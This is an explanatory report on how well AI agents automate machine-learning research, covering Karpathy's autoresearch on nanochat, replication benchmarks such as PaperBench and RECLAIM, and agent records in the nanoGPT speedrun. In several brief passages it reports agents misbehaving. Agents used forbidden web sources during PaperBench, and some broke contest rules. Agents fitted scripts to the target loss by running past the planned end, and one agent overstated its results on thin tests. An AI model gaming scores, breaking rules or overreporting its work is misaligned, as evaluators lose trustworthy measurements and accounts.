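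The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) also mentions the value embeddings, which are extra tables of learned numbers for each token that feed into attention. Karpathy applied no regularisation to them. Regularisation discourages a model from relying on large weights, usually by shrinking every weight slightly at each step so that only those the data keep reinforcing stay large. In his post, Karpathy named four further adjustments, and on Hacker News he described two additions from the second round.

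| Change | Effect | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier for attention scores | Sharpens attention | Bug fix |
| Regularisation of value embeddings | Keeps these weights from growing unchecked | Bug fix |
| Attention windows | Changes how far back some layers can look | Tuning |
| AdamW's "beta" settings | Changes how quickly its running averages forget old gradients | Tuning |
| Weight-decay schedule | Changes how strongly weights shrink at each stage of training | Tuning |
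| Initialisation | Changes the weights' starting values | Tuning |
| Smear gate (second round) | Mixes some of the previous token into the current one | Import |
| Backout connection (second round) | Subtracts some of an earlier layer's output before the final prediction | Import |

The two bug fixes corrected oversights in a program that ran without errors, and a stricter reader could call them tuning as well. None of the eight changes is an invention. Multipliers like the one the agent added were already common in models with QK norm. The smear gate and backout came from the nanoGPT speedrun, where contestants were already using both when *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* was published. The agent looked there because Karpathy had rewritten its instructions to tell it to take inspiration from the contest.

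Even so, in the second round, in March, an agent fitted known techniques into Karpathy's code, which he had told Patel in October that models could not do. The agent read another project's code, rewrote two of its components for nanochat and found that they helped. Karpathy also merged the first round's changes, so they met a standard that October's agents had failed. He rejects record attempts that bloat the code or work at only one model size.

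The March test differed from October's, when the agents had to help build an unfinished program to Karpathy's taste. In March they had a number to lower and started from a finished program, which they might have seen in training. The public version of autoresearch also runs on one GPU, so it avoids the problem that October's agents had failed to solve, which was averaging gradients across GPUs.

The significance of the agent's improvements also depends on how well tuned the baseline was. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha stresses that the agent found something people had missed in a well-tuned codebase. Karpathy also thought he had tuned it well, but he had forgotten some settings. Nanochat had seen far less competition than the speedrun, where rivals would probably have spotted such omissions.

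### Is it hyperparameter search under another name?

Critics raised this objection within hours of the release. In the thread that simonpure opened, abeppu noted that nearly all the improvements on Karpathy's chart were changes to hyperparameters, and asked how the agent would compare with Bayesian optimisation, an older method that fits a statistical model to past results and uses it to choose the next settings to try. If Bayesian optimisation did as well with the same number of five-minute runs, the language model would cost more for the same result.

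Karpathy replied that autoresearch was "very far from hyperparameter tuning" because the agent could change any part of the code, needed no supervision, and could learn from each result. He said this learning helped it find the best value of a setting, whereas a conventional sweep wastes compute by trying many values in parallel.

Only the first reason answers abeppu. Bayesian optimisation also learns from each result and runs without supervision. But someone has to list the settings it may vary, and nanochat had no setting for the missing attention multiplier. In the later discussion, the reader janalsncm argued that Bayesian optimisation would have found most of the agent's changes much faster "if properly parameterized". That is plausible for a batch size or a learning rate, but to include the multiplier, someone would already have had to do the hard part, which was suspecting that attention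 needed one.

Other critics called autoresearch a rediscovery of AutoML, a family of methods that companies such as Google have long used to automate model design and tuning. Kahn (2026) explains in *The Karpathy Loop* that AutoML tends to choose changes by random variation or evolutionary algorithms, while an agent can read papers and form hypotheses. Karpathy called neural architecture search, one branch of AutoML, "totally useless by comparison". He had not published a comparison, but researchers have since tested agents against classical search methods.

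Karpathy conceded that many of the changes seemed to be tuning, and wrote that the models were "cagy" and "scared" when a problem was too open-ended. He blamed the lack of novel research about half on the models and half on the people instructing them. He reported some early success with a "chief scientist" agent that read papers and past results and wrote lists of experiments for junior agents to run. When the objection came up again on 19 March, he said he had briefly considered the name "autotune", and cited the smear gate and backout as new code that went beyond tuning. They do go beyond tuning, but he had told the agent where to find them.

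Karpathy was more confident about what AI companies could do with the method. Kahn quotes him predicting that all the leading laboratories would adopt it, with many agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger ones. He granted that this would be much more complex than editing 630 lines, but called it "just engineering". His own agent was not improving itself, because it tuned a far smaller model than the one it ran on. He also limited the claim to goals that a computer can score efficiently. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* reports his view that models' gains in coding would not carry over smoothly to work that is harder to measure.

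### Reports from other practitioners

METR (2026) classifies autoresearch as an anecdote, alongside other single cases of AI speeding up AI R&D. Other practitioners' reports from 2026 are also anecdotes, but they cover code that Karpathy did not write.

On 19 March, a Hacker News user called jwilber described his work at Nvidia on sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers use to pick out the concepts inside a larger model. Many of their units tend to "die", or stop responding to any input. He had several ideas for preventing this, which required changing the starting weights, the design, the evaluation and the way the program divided its work among processors, which is where Karpathy's agents had gone wrong in October. He reported that Claude could try such ideas one after another, which he considered far beyond hyperparameter search. But he did not say whether any of the ideas had worked,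 and the reader he was answering still wanted examples of agents finding what other tools could not.

The programmer Dan Woods wanted to run Qwen3.5-397B, a Chinese model that takes up 209 gigabytes, on a laptop with 48 gigabytes of memory. He gave Claude Code a 2023 paper by Apple researchers on reading a model's weights from storage as they are needed, and had it run 90 experiments in the style of autoresearch. Willison (2026) reported on 18 March that the resulting code ran the model at more than 5.5 tokens a second, partly because Claude had compressed much of the model to two bits per weight. Claude wrote that the output was indistinguishable from that of a four-bit version, but Willison thought its tests were thin. Woods then found that the two-bit version could no longer use tools properly, a fault that Claude's tests had missed. He switched to four bits, and the speed fell to 4.36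 tokens a second.

On 20 March, the Hacker News user DustinKlent wrote that, in his limited experience, language models were significantly more productive on code for language models than on unrelated work such as robotics, where they worked but he had to do much more himself. If his experience is typical, results on nanochat will overstate how useful agents are in other fields. Those results may still be a fair guide to AI research, which consists largely of writing the kind of code he found the models best at.

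In June, CLS (2026) announced in *Excited to share these preliminary results on our internal autoresearch system* that another automated system, from the company Recursive, had achieved the best results yet on nanochat, on the nanoGPT speedrun and on benchmarks for kernels, the low-level programs that run on GPUs. Recursive used the same system for all three, without adapting it to any of them.

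## Tests of implementing research code that models have not seen

Agents that improved nanochat may have seen its code in training. In 2025 several groups released benchmarks that test more directly whether models can write unfamiliar research code. Zhao and colleagues built the Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark from consecutive records in the nanoGPT speedrun. *ResearchCodeBench* (Tianyu Hua, Harper Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can fill in 212 pieces of code removed from the repositories of 20 recent machine-learning papers. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on the larger task of replicating whole papers.

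| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it does not see | Score | Guard against contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrunning Benchmark | One record's training script, with or without hints about the next | The next record's script | Share of the human speed-up recovered | None, since the records are public |
| ResearchCodeBench | The paper and the surrounding code | The lines to fill in | Share of tasks solved at the first attempt, weighted by lines of code | Comparing each repository's dates with the models' training cutoffs |
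| PaperBench | The paper, its authors' clarifications and access to the web | The authors' code and the grading criteria | Weighted share of the criteria met | A list of forbidden websites and a check of the agents' logs |

### A speedrun task step by step

The Speedrunning Benchmark has 19 tasks. The earliest covers the contest's first improvement, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 31.4. The agent starts from the 45-minute script. Depending on the condition, it also gets no hints, or gets pseudocode (a near-code outline of the program), a prose description, a short imitation of a research paper, or some combination of these. The model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints from the scripts from before and after the improvement, and the researchers checked them.

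The pseudocode for this task includes the following changes:

1. Replace the table of learned position numbers with rotary embeddings.
2. Double the text used in each step, from about 262,000 tokens to 524,000.
3. Hold the learning rate constant after a short warm-up, then lower it steadily to zero.
4. Divide each array of gradients, g, by its overall size, so that g becomes g / (‖g‖ + 10⁻⁶). The old script only capped gradients that were too large.

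The hints contain some errors. The pseudocode lists a new scaling of attention, 1/√(2 × number of layers), as an improvement, but in this 12-layer model that equals the 1/√24 already in the script. The prose hint describes a change in learning rate from 0.0015 to 0.0018 as a threefold increase, when it is 20%. An agent has to work out which parts of the hint matter, as someone reading a badly written paper would, and some failures may be due to the hints.

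The agent edits the script, runs it on eight H100s and tries again, for up to 20 hours in total. If the old record took a minutes, the next human record took b and the agent's best script takes x, then

fraction of speed-up recovered = (a − x) / (a − b).

By the contest's published times, an agent that reached 37 minutes would score

(45 − 37) / (45 − 31.4) = 8 / 13.6 ≈ 59%.

OpenAI's o3-mini did about as well on this task when given all three hints, but later records were harder. Averaged over the 19 tasks, o3-mini recovered at most 46% of the speed-up, and no agent recovered more than 20% without hints.

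Many attempts crashed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet eventually produced more scripts that crashed than ran. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scripts crashed less often but achieved little speedup, apparently because they did not correctly implement the faster method in the hint. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that it broke the code by attempting complicated changes.

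These scores describe models from early 2025. Agents have since entered the contest itself and competed for new records.

### How scores have changed since 2025

Models also scored low at first on the other two benchmarks. Hua and colleagues tested more than 30 models on ResearchCodeBench, and all of them solved fewer than 40% of the tasks.

PaperBench tests whether AI agents can replicate 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The researchers worked with an author of each paper to divide its replication into pass-or-fail criteria, 8,316 in all. Some concern whether the code looks correct, and others whether it ran or whether its results match the paper's. A language model grades each criterion, because a person would need tens of hours to grade one attempt. The agent's program must run from scratch on a fresh machine, so the agent cannot type in the expected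 results.

The best agent in the main comparison, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also recruited eight people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, compared with 26.6% for OpenAI's o1. The model led at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the people overtook it after about a day. They could use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so the human baseline includes some help from AI.

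*Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) reports higher scores on the full benchmark. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, scored 29.5%, and AiScientist, a system running the Chinese model GLM-5, scored 33.7%. In AiScientist, one agent delegates work to specialists, and they all record their plans, results and failures in shared files. GLM-5 scored only 22.6% in the simple harness from the 2025 study, so about a third of AiScientist's score came from organising the work better. These figures are not strictly comparable with the original ones, because a different model graded the work and the agents had 24 hours instead of 12.

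Agents have improved more on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. Agents in these competitions can use any method that scores well, but to replicate a paper they have to make a particular method work. PaperBench may also understate what agents can do, since even the original authors' code is often incomplete or buggy and would not earn full marks.

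*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used newer papers and a stricter definition of success. The agent had to reproduce one specified result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. For a paper on adapting image models, for example, it had to reach 79.42% accuracy on a set of satellite images, within a stated tolerance. A separate model traced each reported number to the run that produced it, and a number copied from the paper scored zero.

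| What the paper's authors released | What the agent must do | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | Run the experiment | 41% |
| Code and data | Train the model, then run it | 27% |
| No code | Write the method from the paper | 15% |

The drop from 41% to 15% fits the view that unfamiliar code is harder, although each row covers different papers. The 41% is more surprising, because those papers came with everything necessary and the best agent still failed on most of them, despite having little research code to write. Failed attempts used only 29% of their computing allowance on average, so a lack of computing power does not explain the failures. The agents' most common error, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. In its better attempts, AiScientist spent more of its effort on checking.

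People also find replication hard. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long-running effort, published in 2019, that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without using the original code. That is far above 15%, but RECLAIM tested four models that were not the strongest available and gave each one attempt per paper. Its results are therefore better evidence about mid-range agents in 2026 than about what the leading companies can do. Researchers have also begun to test replication outside machine learning. *PaperBenchX* (2026) covers 12 research areas and reruns each agent's work from a clean start.

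### Keeping the answers out of the training data

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their models might have seen some of the record-setting scripts in training, but the models still could not reproduce them. Such contamination usually raises scores, so the low scores from 2025 are convincing despite it. A high score from a newer model would be harder to interpret, because all the scripts have been public since May 2025.

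Code in an agent's training data is a bigger problem for these tests than papers are. An agent that has seen the paper's repository may be able to write the answer from memory. Having read the paper in training gives it little advantage if the researchers provide the paper during the test anyway.

Hua and colleagues handled this by comparing dates. Thirteen of their 20 repositories began after January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models they tested. Every model did worse on those 13 than on the full set, possibly because memory had helped with the older papers, though newer papers may also be harder. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that scores on its own replication tasks were lower for more recent papers for every agent, including those running Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The paper suggests that the models had read less about recent papers and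 that recent experiments need more computing, which makes it harder to design a version that fits in the hour allowed. Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same papers would help separate these explanations.

A comparison of dates also becomes outdated as new models are trained. A model trained in 2026 may have seen all 20 repositories, including the 13 that were safe in 2025. Salunkhe and colleagues designed RECLAIM so that they can rebuild it each year from new papers. Its papers without released code offer further protection, since models have no official version to memorize.

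An agent with web access can also look up the answer during the test. Starace and colleagues forbade agents from using the original authors' repositories or other known replications, then searched the agents' logs for those web addresses. Agents had used a forbidden source in 10 of 646 runs, and the researchers set those scores to zero.

### Unfamiliar languages and libraries

Most of these tests vary many things at once, so they cannot isolate the cause Karpathy proposed. If he was right, a model that can solve a problem in ordinary code should struggle when the same problem requires unusual code.

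*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested models on 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two numbers to classic textbook algorithms. The best models solved all 80 in Python and in JavaScript. Models were then asked to solve the same problems in esoteric languages, which are deliberately strange and have almost no practical use. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change its contents. Another, Shakespeare, has programs that read as the dialogue of a play. The models received each language's documentation and, in some conditions, solved examples or up to five rounds of feedback from running their programs. No model solved more than about 11% of the problems in any of the esoteric languages.

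In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) later gave agents the same problems in four of the languages. This time the agents could keep files and run programs any number of times before submitting an answer, which was checked against hidden tests. They had three submissions per problem. Both studies tested GPT-5.4.

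| Language | Public repositories on GitHub | GPT-5.4 without an agent's tools (best of five methods) | GPT-5.4 as an agent | Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6% | 99% | 5% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11% | 100% | 5% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% | 81% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 3% | 100% | 8% |

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents succeeded largely by writing Python programs that generated the code, instead of writing in the unfamiliar language themselves. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand and failed the hidden tests. It then wrote a Python generator that produced 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. When the researchers banned generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27. GPT-5.4 still solved about six times as many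 problems as it had without an agent's tools.

Unfamiliar code therefore lowers models' performance, but a strong agent can make up for much of the loss by experimenting. Karpathy's October verdict may have depended on how well agents could do this at the time. In the speedrunning study, o3-mini agents generally did no better when they built on their earlier attempts than when they made the same number of independent ones. In the language study, extra chances to run code helped Opus 4.6, but Haiku 4.5 still scored near zero on Brainfuck and Befunge-98.

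However, the experiments do not control for difficulty, since people find these languages hard too. Brainfuck has 16 times as many public repositories as Whitespace, yet Haiku solved 81% of the problems in Whitespace and 5% in Brainfuck. How hard a language is to use seems to affect performance at least as much as how rarely a model has seen it.

Zhao and colleagues ran a small test of whether models could use an unfamiliar library, a task closer to ordinary research. Record 12 of the speedrun used FlexAttention, a part of PyTorch released in August 2024, possibly after the models' training data ended. On average, o3-mini recovered 10% of the time that the human contestant had saved with it. When the researchers added an explanation of FlexAttention, with examples, to the instructions, o3-mini's score fell to 6% and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 9% to 7%. The explanation should have helped if the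 models had only lacked information, so the result suggests that they also had trouble using information they were given, as some of Karpathy's readers suspected of the agents on nanochat.

The agents working on nanochat were proficient in PyTorch and kept reverting to its usual way of averaging gradients, while a model writing Brainfuck has few default patterns to revert to. Researchers could test for this reversion directly with two versions of a program that do the same thing, one conventional and one arranged like Karpathy's nanochat code. They would ask agents to make the same change to each and count how often the agents restored the conventional code.

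### Understanding an idea, writing it and fitting it in

An agent may fail because it does not understand an idea, because it understands the idea but implements it incorrectly, or because its code conflicts with the existing program. Karpathy complained mostly about the third problem. The three problems have different remedies. Some of the experiments distinguish between them, which a single score cannot do.

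Hua and colleagues tested whether models understood a paper by comparing their results with and without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 solved up to 30 percentage points more of the tasks with the paper, so they could evidently use an idea from it. Smaller models gained almost nothing or did worse. In the speedrun tasks, o3-mini recovered at least 40% of the speed-up when given only the pseudocode, but only 12% to 26% when given only the prose or the imitation paper. Much of its trouble came from turning a description into definite steps, which the pseudocode already provided.

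Sharma and colleagues separated understanding a strategy from writing the code for it more clearly. They advised weaker agents to do what the strongest ones had done, which was to write a generator, build reusable parts and test them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with this advice, the same number as without it. When the researchers also supplied working helper code, but no solutions, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 problems to 8 with the advice and 53 with the code. Both agents could use the strategy but not build the tools it required. Haiku 4.5, however, solved only 7 even with the code.

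Code that looks right may still not work. In a cheaper version of PaperBench, the grader reads the agent's code without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4% on that version, but 24.4% in the same harness when the code also had to run and match the paper's results.

PaperBench is a weak test of fitting code into an existing program, because the agent starts with an empty folder and can choose its own conventions. The speedrun tasks test this better, and Zhao and colleagues made them harder by having o3-mini continue from its own scripts. The model recovered about 60% of the next speed-up when it started from the human version of record 2, but only about 20% when it started from its own version, and nothing one record later. A research system has to build on its own work for months, so a weakness like this could stop it from making progress even if it handled single tasks well. However, o3-mini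 dates from early 2025, and the agents that improved nanochat in March 2026 stacked about 20 changes without the same collapse.

### Answers that people had already found

In all of these research benchmarks, a person had found the answer before the agent started. The speedrun hints describe only the change that worked. The contestant who set record 2 had to find out by experiment that rotary embeddings and a different learning rate would save 13.6 minutes. An agent with the hint is told that the saving exists and where to look for it, and an agent replicating a paper is given the number it should get.

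The speedrun tasks without hints are closer to research because the agent has to find its own improvement. But a better script is known to exist for each task, while someone trying to beat the latest record can't be sure that one does. Zhao and colleagues call reproduction a necessary but not sufficient skill for an autonomous researcher. Researchers at Berkeley have made a harder test from this format by deleting a published paper's main contribution from its code and asking agents to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 28 of 48 cases, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests*.

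## Human and AI contributions to the nanoGPT speedrun

People have been setting nanoGPT speedrun records since 2024 with no existing solution to copy. The contest's public history shows what they changed and how much time each change saved, which makes it the best available baseline for judging what AI agents have added.

### Where the human speed-up came from

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records on the main track, cutting the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. In April 2026, METR divided this gain according to where the ideas came from. Imported ideas sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas by a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the contest by a factor of 1.6.

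These factors multiply, because each record speeds up a program that earlier records had already made faster:

6.7 × 3.0 × 1.6 ≈ 32,

which matches the 31-fold total apart from rounding. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which makes it possible to divide the credit:

ln 6.7 + ln 3.0 + ln 1.6 = 1.90 + 1.10 + 0.47 = 3.47.

Invention accounts for 0.47 of the total log speedup of 3.47, or about 14%. Muon alone contributed about half of that by cutting the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, a log speedup of ln(31.4 / 24.9) = 0.23.

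Early on, a system able only to import and adapt existing techniques could have done roughly 86% of the work, because the original script lacked many techniques that were already common elsewhere. Contributors spent the first 20 records mostly catching up, and Muon was the only invention among them. Later records relied more on invention. METR classes a third of the next 57 as inventions, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the improvements from the second half of 2025 had not appeared anywhere outside the contest.

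Those 57 records took the time from 2.99 minutes to 1.43, a factor of 2.1. Without Muon, the contribution from inventions is about 1.6 / 1.26, or 1.27, so their share of the later progress was roughly

ln 1.27 / ln 2.1 ≈ 0.24 / 0.74 ≈ 32%.

An agent that enters the contest now faces these later conditions, when most of the techniques that were easy to import have already been used. Even the 32% leaves out invention that happened elsewhere, since every imported technique was new when someone first devised it.

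METR also estimates that an invented change took roughly eight times as much effort as an imported one for each 1% of training time saved. In interviews with METR, two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. METR then had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussion. Using both sources, it arrived at about 16 hours for each 1% saved, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

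The figure is very uncertain. The contributor of record 46 remembered spending 40 hours reading and experimenting, while the model's estimate was about 7. Both contributors said that most of their time went into ideas that failed, and the public history leaves those ideas out. Anyone who judges people or agents by their records alone will overestimate how often their ideas work.

### Records credited to AI agents

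By April 2026 the official history credited an AI agent, alongside a human, with four of the 77 records. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists the time before and after every record since January 2025, which shows how much time each agent saved.

| Record | Agent and developer | Change | Seconds before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge, from Hiverge AI | More efficient training across several GPUs, and better control of shortcut connections between layers | 159.4 to 157.5 | 1.2% |
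| 60 | Locus, from Intology | Several steps of the loss calculation combined into one GPU program | 106.9 to 105.9 | 0.9% |
| 69 | Aster, from Aster Lab | Better use of memory by the GPU programs | 92.1 to 91.68 | 0.5% |
| 72 | Station, from Dualverse AI | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter stretches of text early in training | 90.96 to 89.76 | 1.3% |

METR rates all four as shallow to moderate, and as imported or adapted. These ratings seem fair, since programmers routinely combine GPU operations to avoid moving data in and out of memory, and raising the minimum learning rate is hyperparameter tuning. Station's most interesting find was that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting called "window_size", a bug that people had missed for months. Karpathy's agent found a similar oversight in nanochat, whose attention lacked a multiplier.

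Four agent records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. These records cut training time by about 1.0% each on average, compared with 1.4% for the other 42 records numbered 32 to 77. If a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random would include none about 20% of the time, since (2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20. METR also found that the four did not look very different from a random sample of recent human contributions.

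It is also hard to tell how much the agents contributed. Their developers built them specially for research and optimisation, and did not disclose how much the computing cost, how many attempts failed or how closely the human partner guided the work. An agent that succeeds once in ten tries gets the same credit as one that succeeds once in ten thousand. Records counted as human may also include AI contributions, because METR counts a record as AI-made only if the official history credits an agent. If someone got an idea from a chatbot and submitted it under their own name only, the record counts as human.

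### Agents that could read other contestants' work

Prime Intellect supplied much of this missing detail in May 2026 by publishing the logs of its agents' runs, including the failures. It ran Codex (with GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) for two weeks on the track that scores optimizers by how many training steps they need to reach a target loss. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 processor-hours on Nvidia H200s, a newer version of the H100. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps and Codex in 2,950, compared with the human record of 2,990.

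The agents used far more compute than people usually do. The two contributors METR interviewed had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The agents' 14,000 H100 hours would cost $42,000 at $3 an hour, the price Karpathy's notes imply. The comparison is loose because the tracks differ.

Claude's 2% lead over the human record depended heavily on other contestants' work. Both agents could read the proposals that people submitted to the contest's public repository. Claude's final recipe used Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contestant called nilin had proposed during the experiment. Claude found it only because it had stopped working and Prime Intellect's restart prompted it to check the proposals again. Neither agent reliably checked for new proposals after starting. Claude's best result was 3,100 steps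 in the first session and 3,040 in a later one. By then people had overtaken both agents, and Prime Intellect ran a final session in which the agents built on the newer human work and passed the human contestants again.

In a separate phase, the harness required every idea to pass a novelty check, and none of the ideas improved on the baseline. This phase tested originality more directly than the record does, but it was a single phase with two models, and most new ideas from people also fail. A strict novelty check can also exclude good ideas built from publicly known parts, and might have excluded Muon.

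The agents' poor testing could also lead them to reject good ideas. When they tried a new optimizer, they did not always retune basic settings such as the learning rate, so it could lose to one that people had already tuned. Prime Intellect suspects this is why the agents gave up on the optimizers Shampoo and SOAP in the first session. Both agents' final recipes did use SOAP for part of the model. Codex was also slow to connect related ideas. It tested NorMuon, which rescales Muon's update after the main matrix calculation, but took about 74 hours to try MuonEq, which rescales before that calculation.

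The agents also did not work entirely alone. Prime Intellect's staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress, but also when an agent broke the rules, needed restarting or spent too long on one method. In one important early intervention, staff explained that the agents should keep improving on each new record, not merely beat 3,500 steps. The instructions had included this from the start.

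Claude repeatedly treated its work as finished and waited for a reply, despite instructions to continue. In the first session it lost about 22 hours this way. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings.

### What $10,000 of agent time bought

METR has tried to compare the cost of agents' progress with the cost of human progress. It started agents running six different models from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the rent of the GPUs. Then it calculated an "expenditure horizon" for each model, meaning the budget at which a person would have made as much progress as the agent. If s(x) is the percentage of training time that an agent has saved after spending x dollars, the horizon is the point where

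s(x) = x / 2,500.

The agent is a better buy than a person only for budgets below its horizon, which was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. By the end of their runs, Opus 4.8 had cut training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%, equivalent to one or two typical human contributions. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR reran the scripts.

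The horizons depend on METR's uncertain estimate of human costs. Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120 if a person can save 1% for $1,000, and rises to $14,400 if saving 1% takes $10,000. METR also thinks its own harness was wasteful. Each agent had 32 GPUs throughout its run, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. A better harness would lower the cost, but METR doubts it would raise the agents' largest gains by much.

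The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two newest models' changes and thought that about 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept. Their favourite was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text to the GPUs. The agent arrived at this change by studying how long each training step took. But most of the changes were "fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words, and less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions of the script, largely by varying a few settings.

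The maintainer rejected other changes because they were fitted too closely to the target loss. Opus 4.8, for example, let training run past its planned end and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target. GPT-5.5 froze part of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. The maintainer considered freezing weights late in training a reasonable technique, but found this version too brittle.

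METR believes the models did not know about the records set after number 78, so their valid improvements were probably their own discoveries. Prior knowledge is harder to rule out when runs start from an older record. When METR started some runs from record 12, it found that the models' training data had contaminated the test.

### Agents without the internet

Intology, which developed Locus, gave agents no internet access in its own test, NanoGPT-Bench. Each agent had about 2.7 days on a machine with eight H100s. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the agents recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months.

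Prime Intellect's own study, published in August 2026, was much larger, with 153 runs by 18 models on the optimizer track. The agents received a training script with well-tuned settings and knew that a better method existed, but had no internet access. In its May experiment, Prime Intellect had suspected that agents struggled to come up with new ideas because they focused too much on other people's proposals.

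The baseline needed 3,290 steps to reach the target, and the best human entry needed 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, so it closed

(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 ≈ 81.7%

of the gap. The table shows the best run for several models. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appears twice because Prime Intellect tried it in two harnesses.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of gap closed | Days of agent time |
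|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, in Prime Intellect's harness | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3, in its developer's harness | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Two runs of the same model in the same harness were typically about 54 steps apart after a day, so the 10 steps between Opus 5 and Kimi K3 could easily be luck. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs, compared them after about a day and continued the most promising one, so the scores reflect good attempts. Fable 5 also ran three times as long as Opus 5. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had closed 41% of the gap and Opus 5 had closed 36%. Still, these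 two models led whether Prime Intellect compared the runs by time, number of experiments or amount of text produced.

The 81.7% depends on how strictly the results are checked. The contest's organisers had accepted the baseline at 3,250 steps, but it needed 3,290 to pass Prime Intellect's stricter test. The human entry of 2,600 steps was a claim that the organisers had not yet merged into the official records. If the stricter test also added 40 steps to the human entry, Fable 5's share would rise to 564 / 650, or 87%.

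GPT-5.5's weak result shows how much the conditions matter. In May the same model had got down to 2,950 steps in Codex, with access to other contestants' work, occasional help from staff and thousands of GPU-hours. In August it got down only to 3,234, after about a day on eight GPUs with none of that support. The two runs differed in too many ways to tell how much each advantage contributed.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The agents improved the optimizer's preconditioning, which rescales gradients to suit the shape of the loss, and set upper and lower limits on the size of weights and updates. They also kept the learning rate high for longer and averaged the weights from the last part of training. All of these resemble published methods. Fable 5's score therefore also shows that a skilled experimenter can get most of the way to the human record on this track with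 known ideas.

Removing internet access did not fix the models' lack of originality, though in a few trial runs they seemed slightly more creative without a tool for searching papers. Prime Intellect says it can't tell whether the lack of new methods is due to the models' limits or the contest's design. The contest may well discourage originality, since an agent told to keep lowering the step count can make steady progress by tuning, while trying a new method may take days of computing and yield nothing.

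### How the stronger agents experimented

Most of the agents in the August study came up with similar ideas. The stronger ones did better mainly because they handled noise more carefully and returned to ideas that had failed.

Two runs of the same script end with slightly different losses, because each random seed gives different starting weights. To claim a record, an agent therefore had to train its model eight times, on seeds it could not choose, and get an average loss below 3.27859. The target was 3.28, so the safety margin was 0.00141. Prime Intellect chose it so that a script whose true average was only 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. For a normal distribution, that means a margin of about 3.1 standard errors. If σ is the standard deviation of a single run, then

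0.00141 ≈ 3.1 × σ / √8, so σ ≈ 0.0013.

The difference between two single runs on different seeds would have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0013, or about 0.0018. An agent that tests each idea once can easily mistake luck for an improvement or discard a small real gain.

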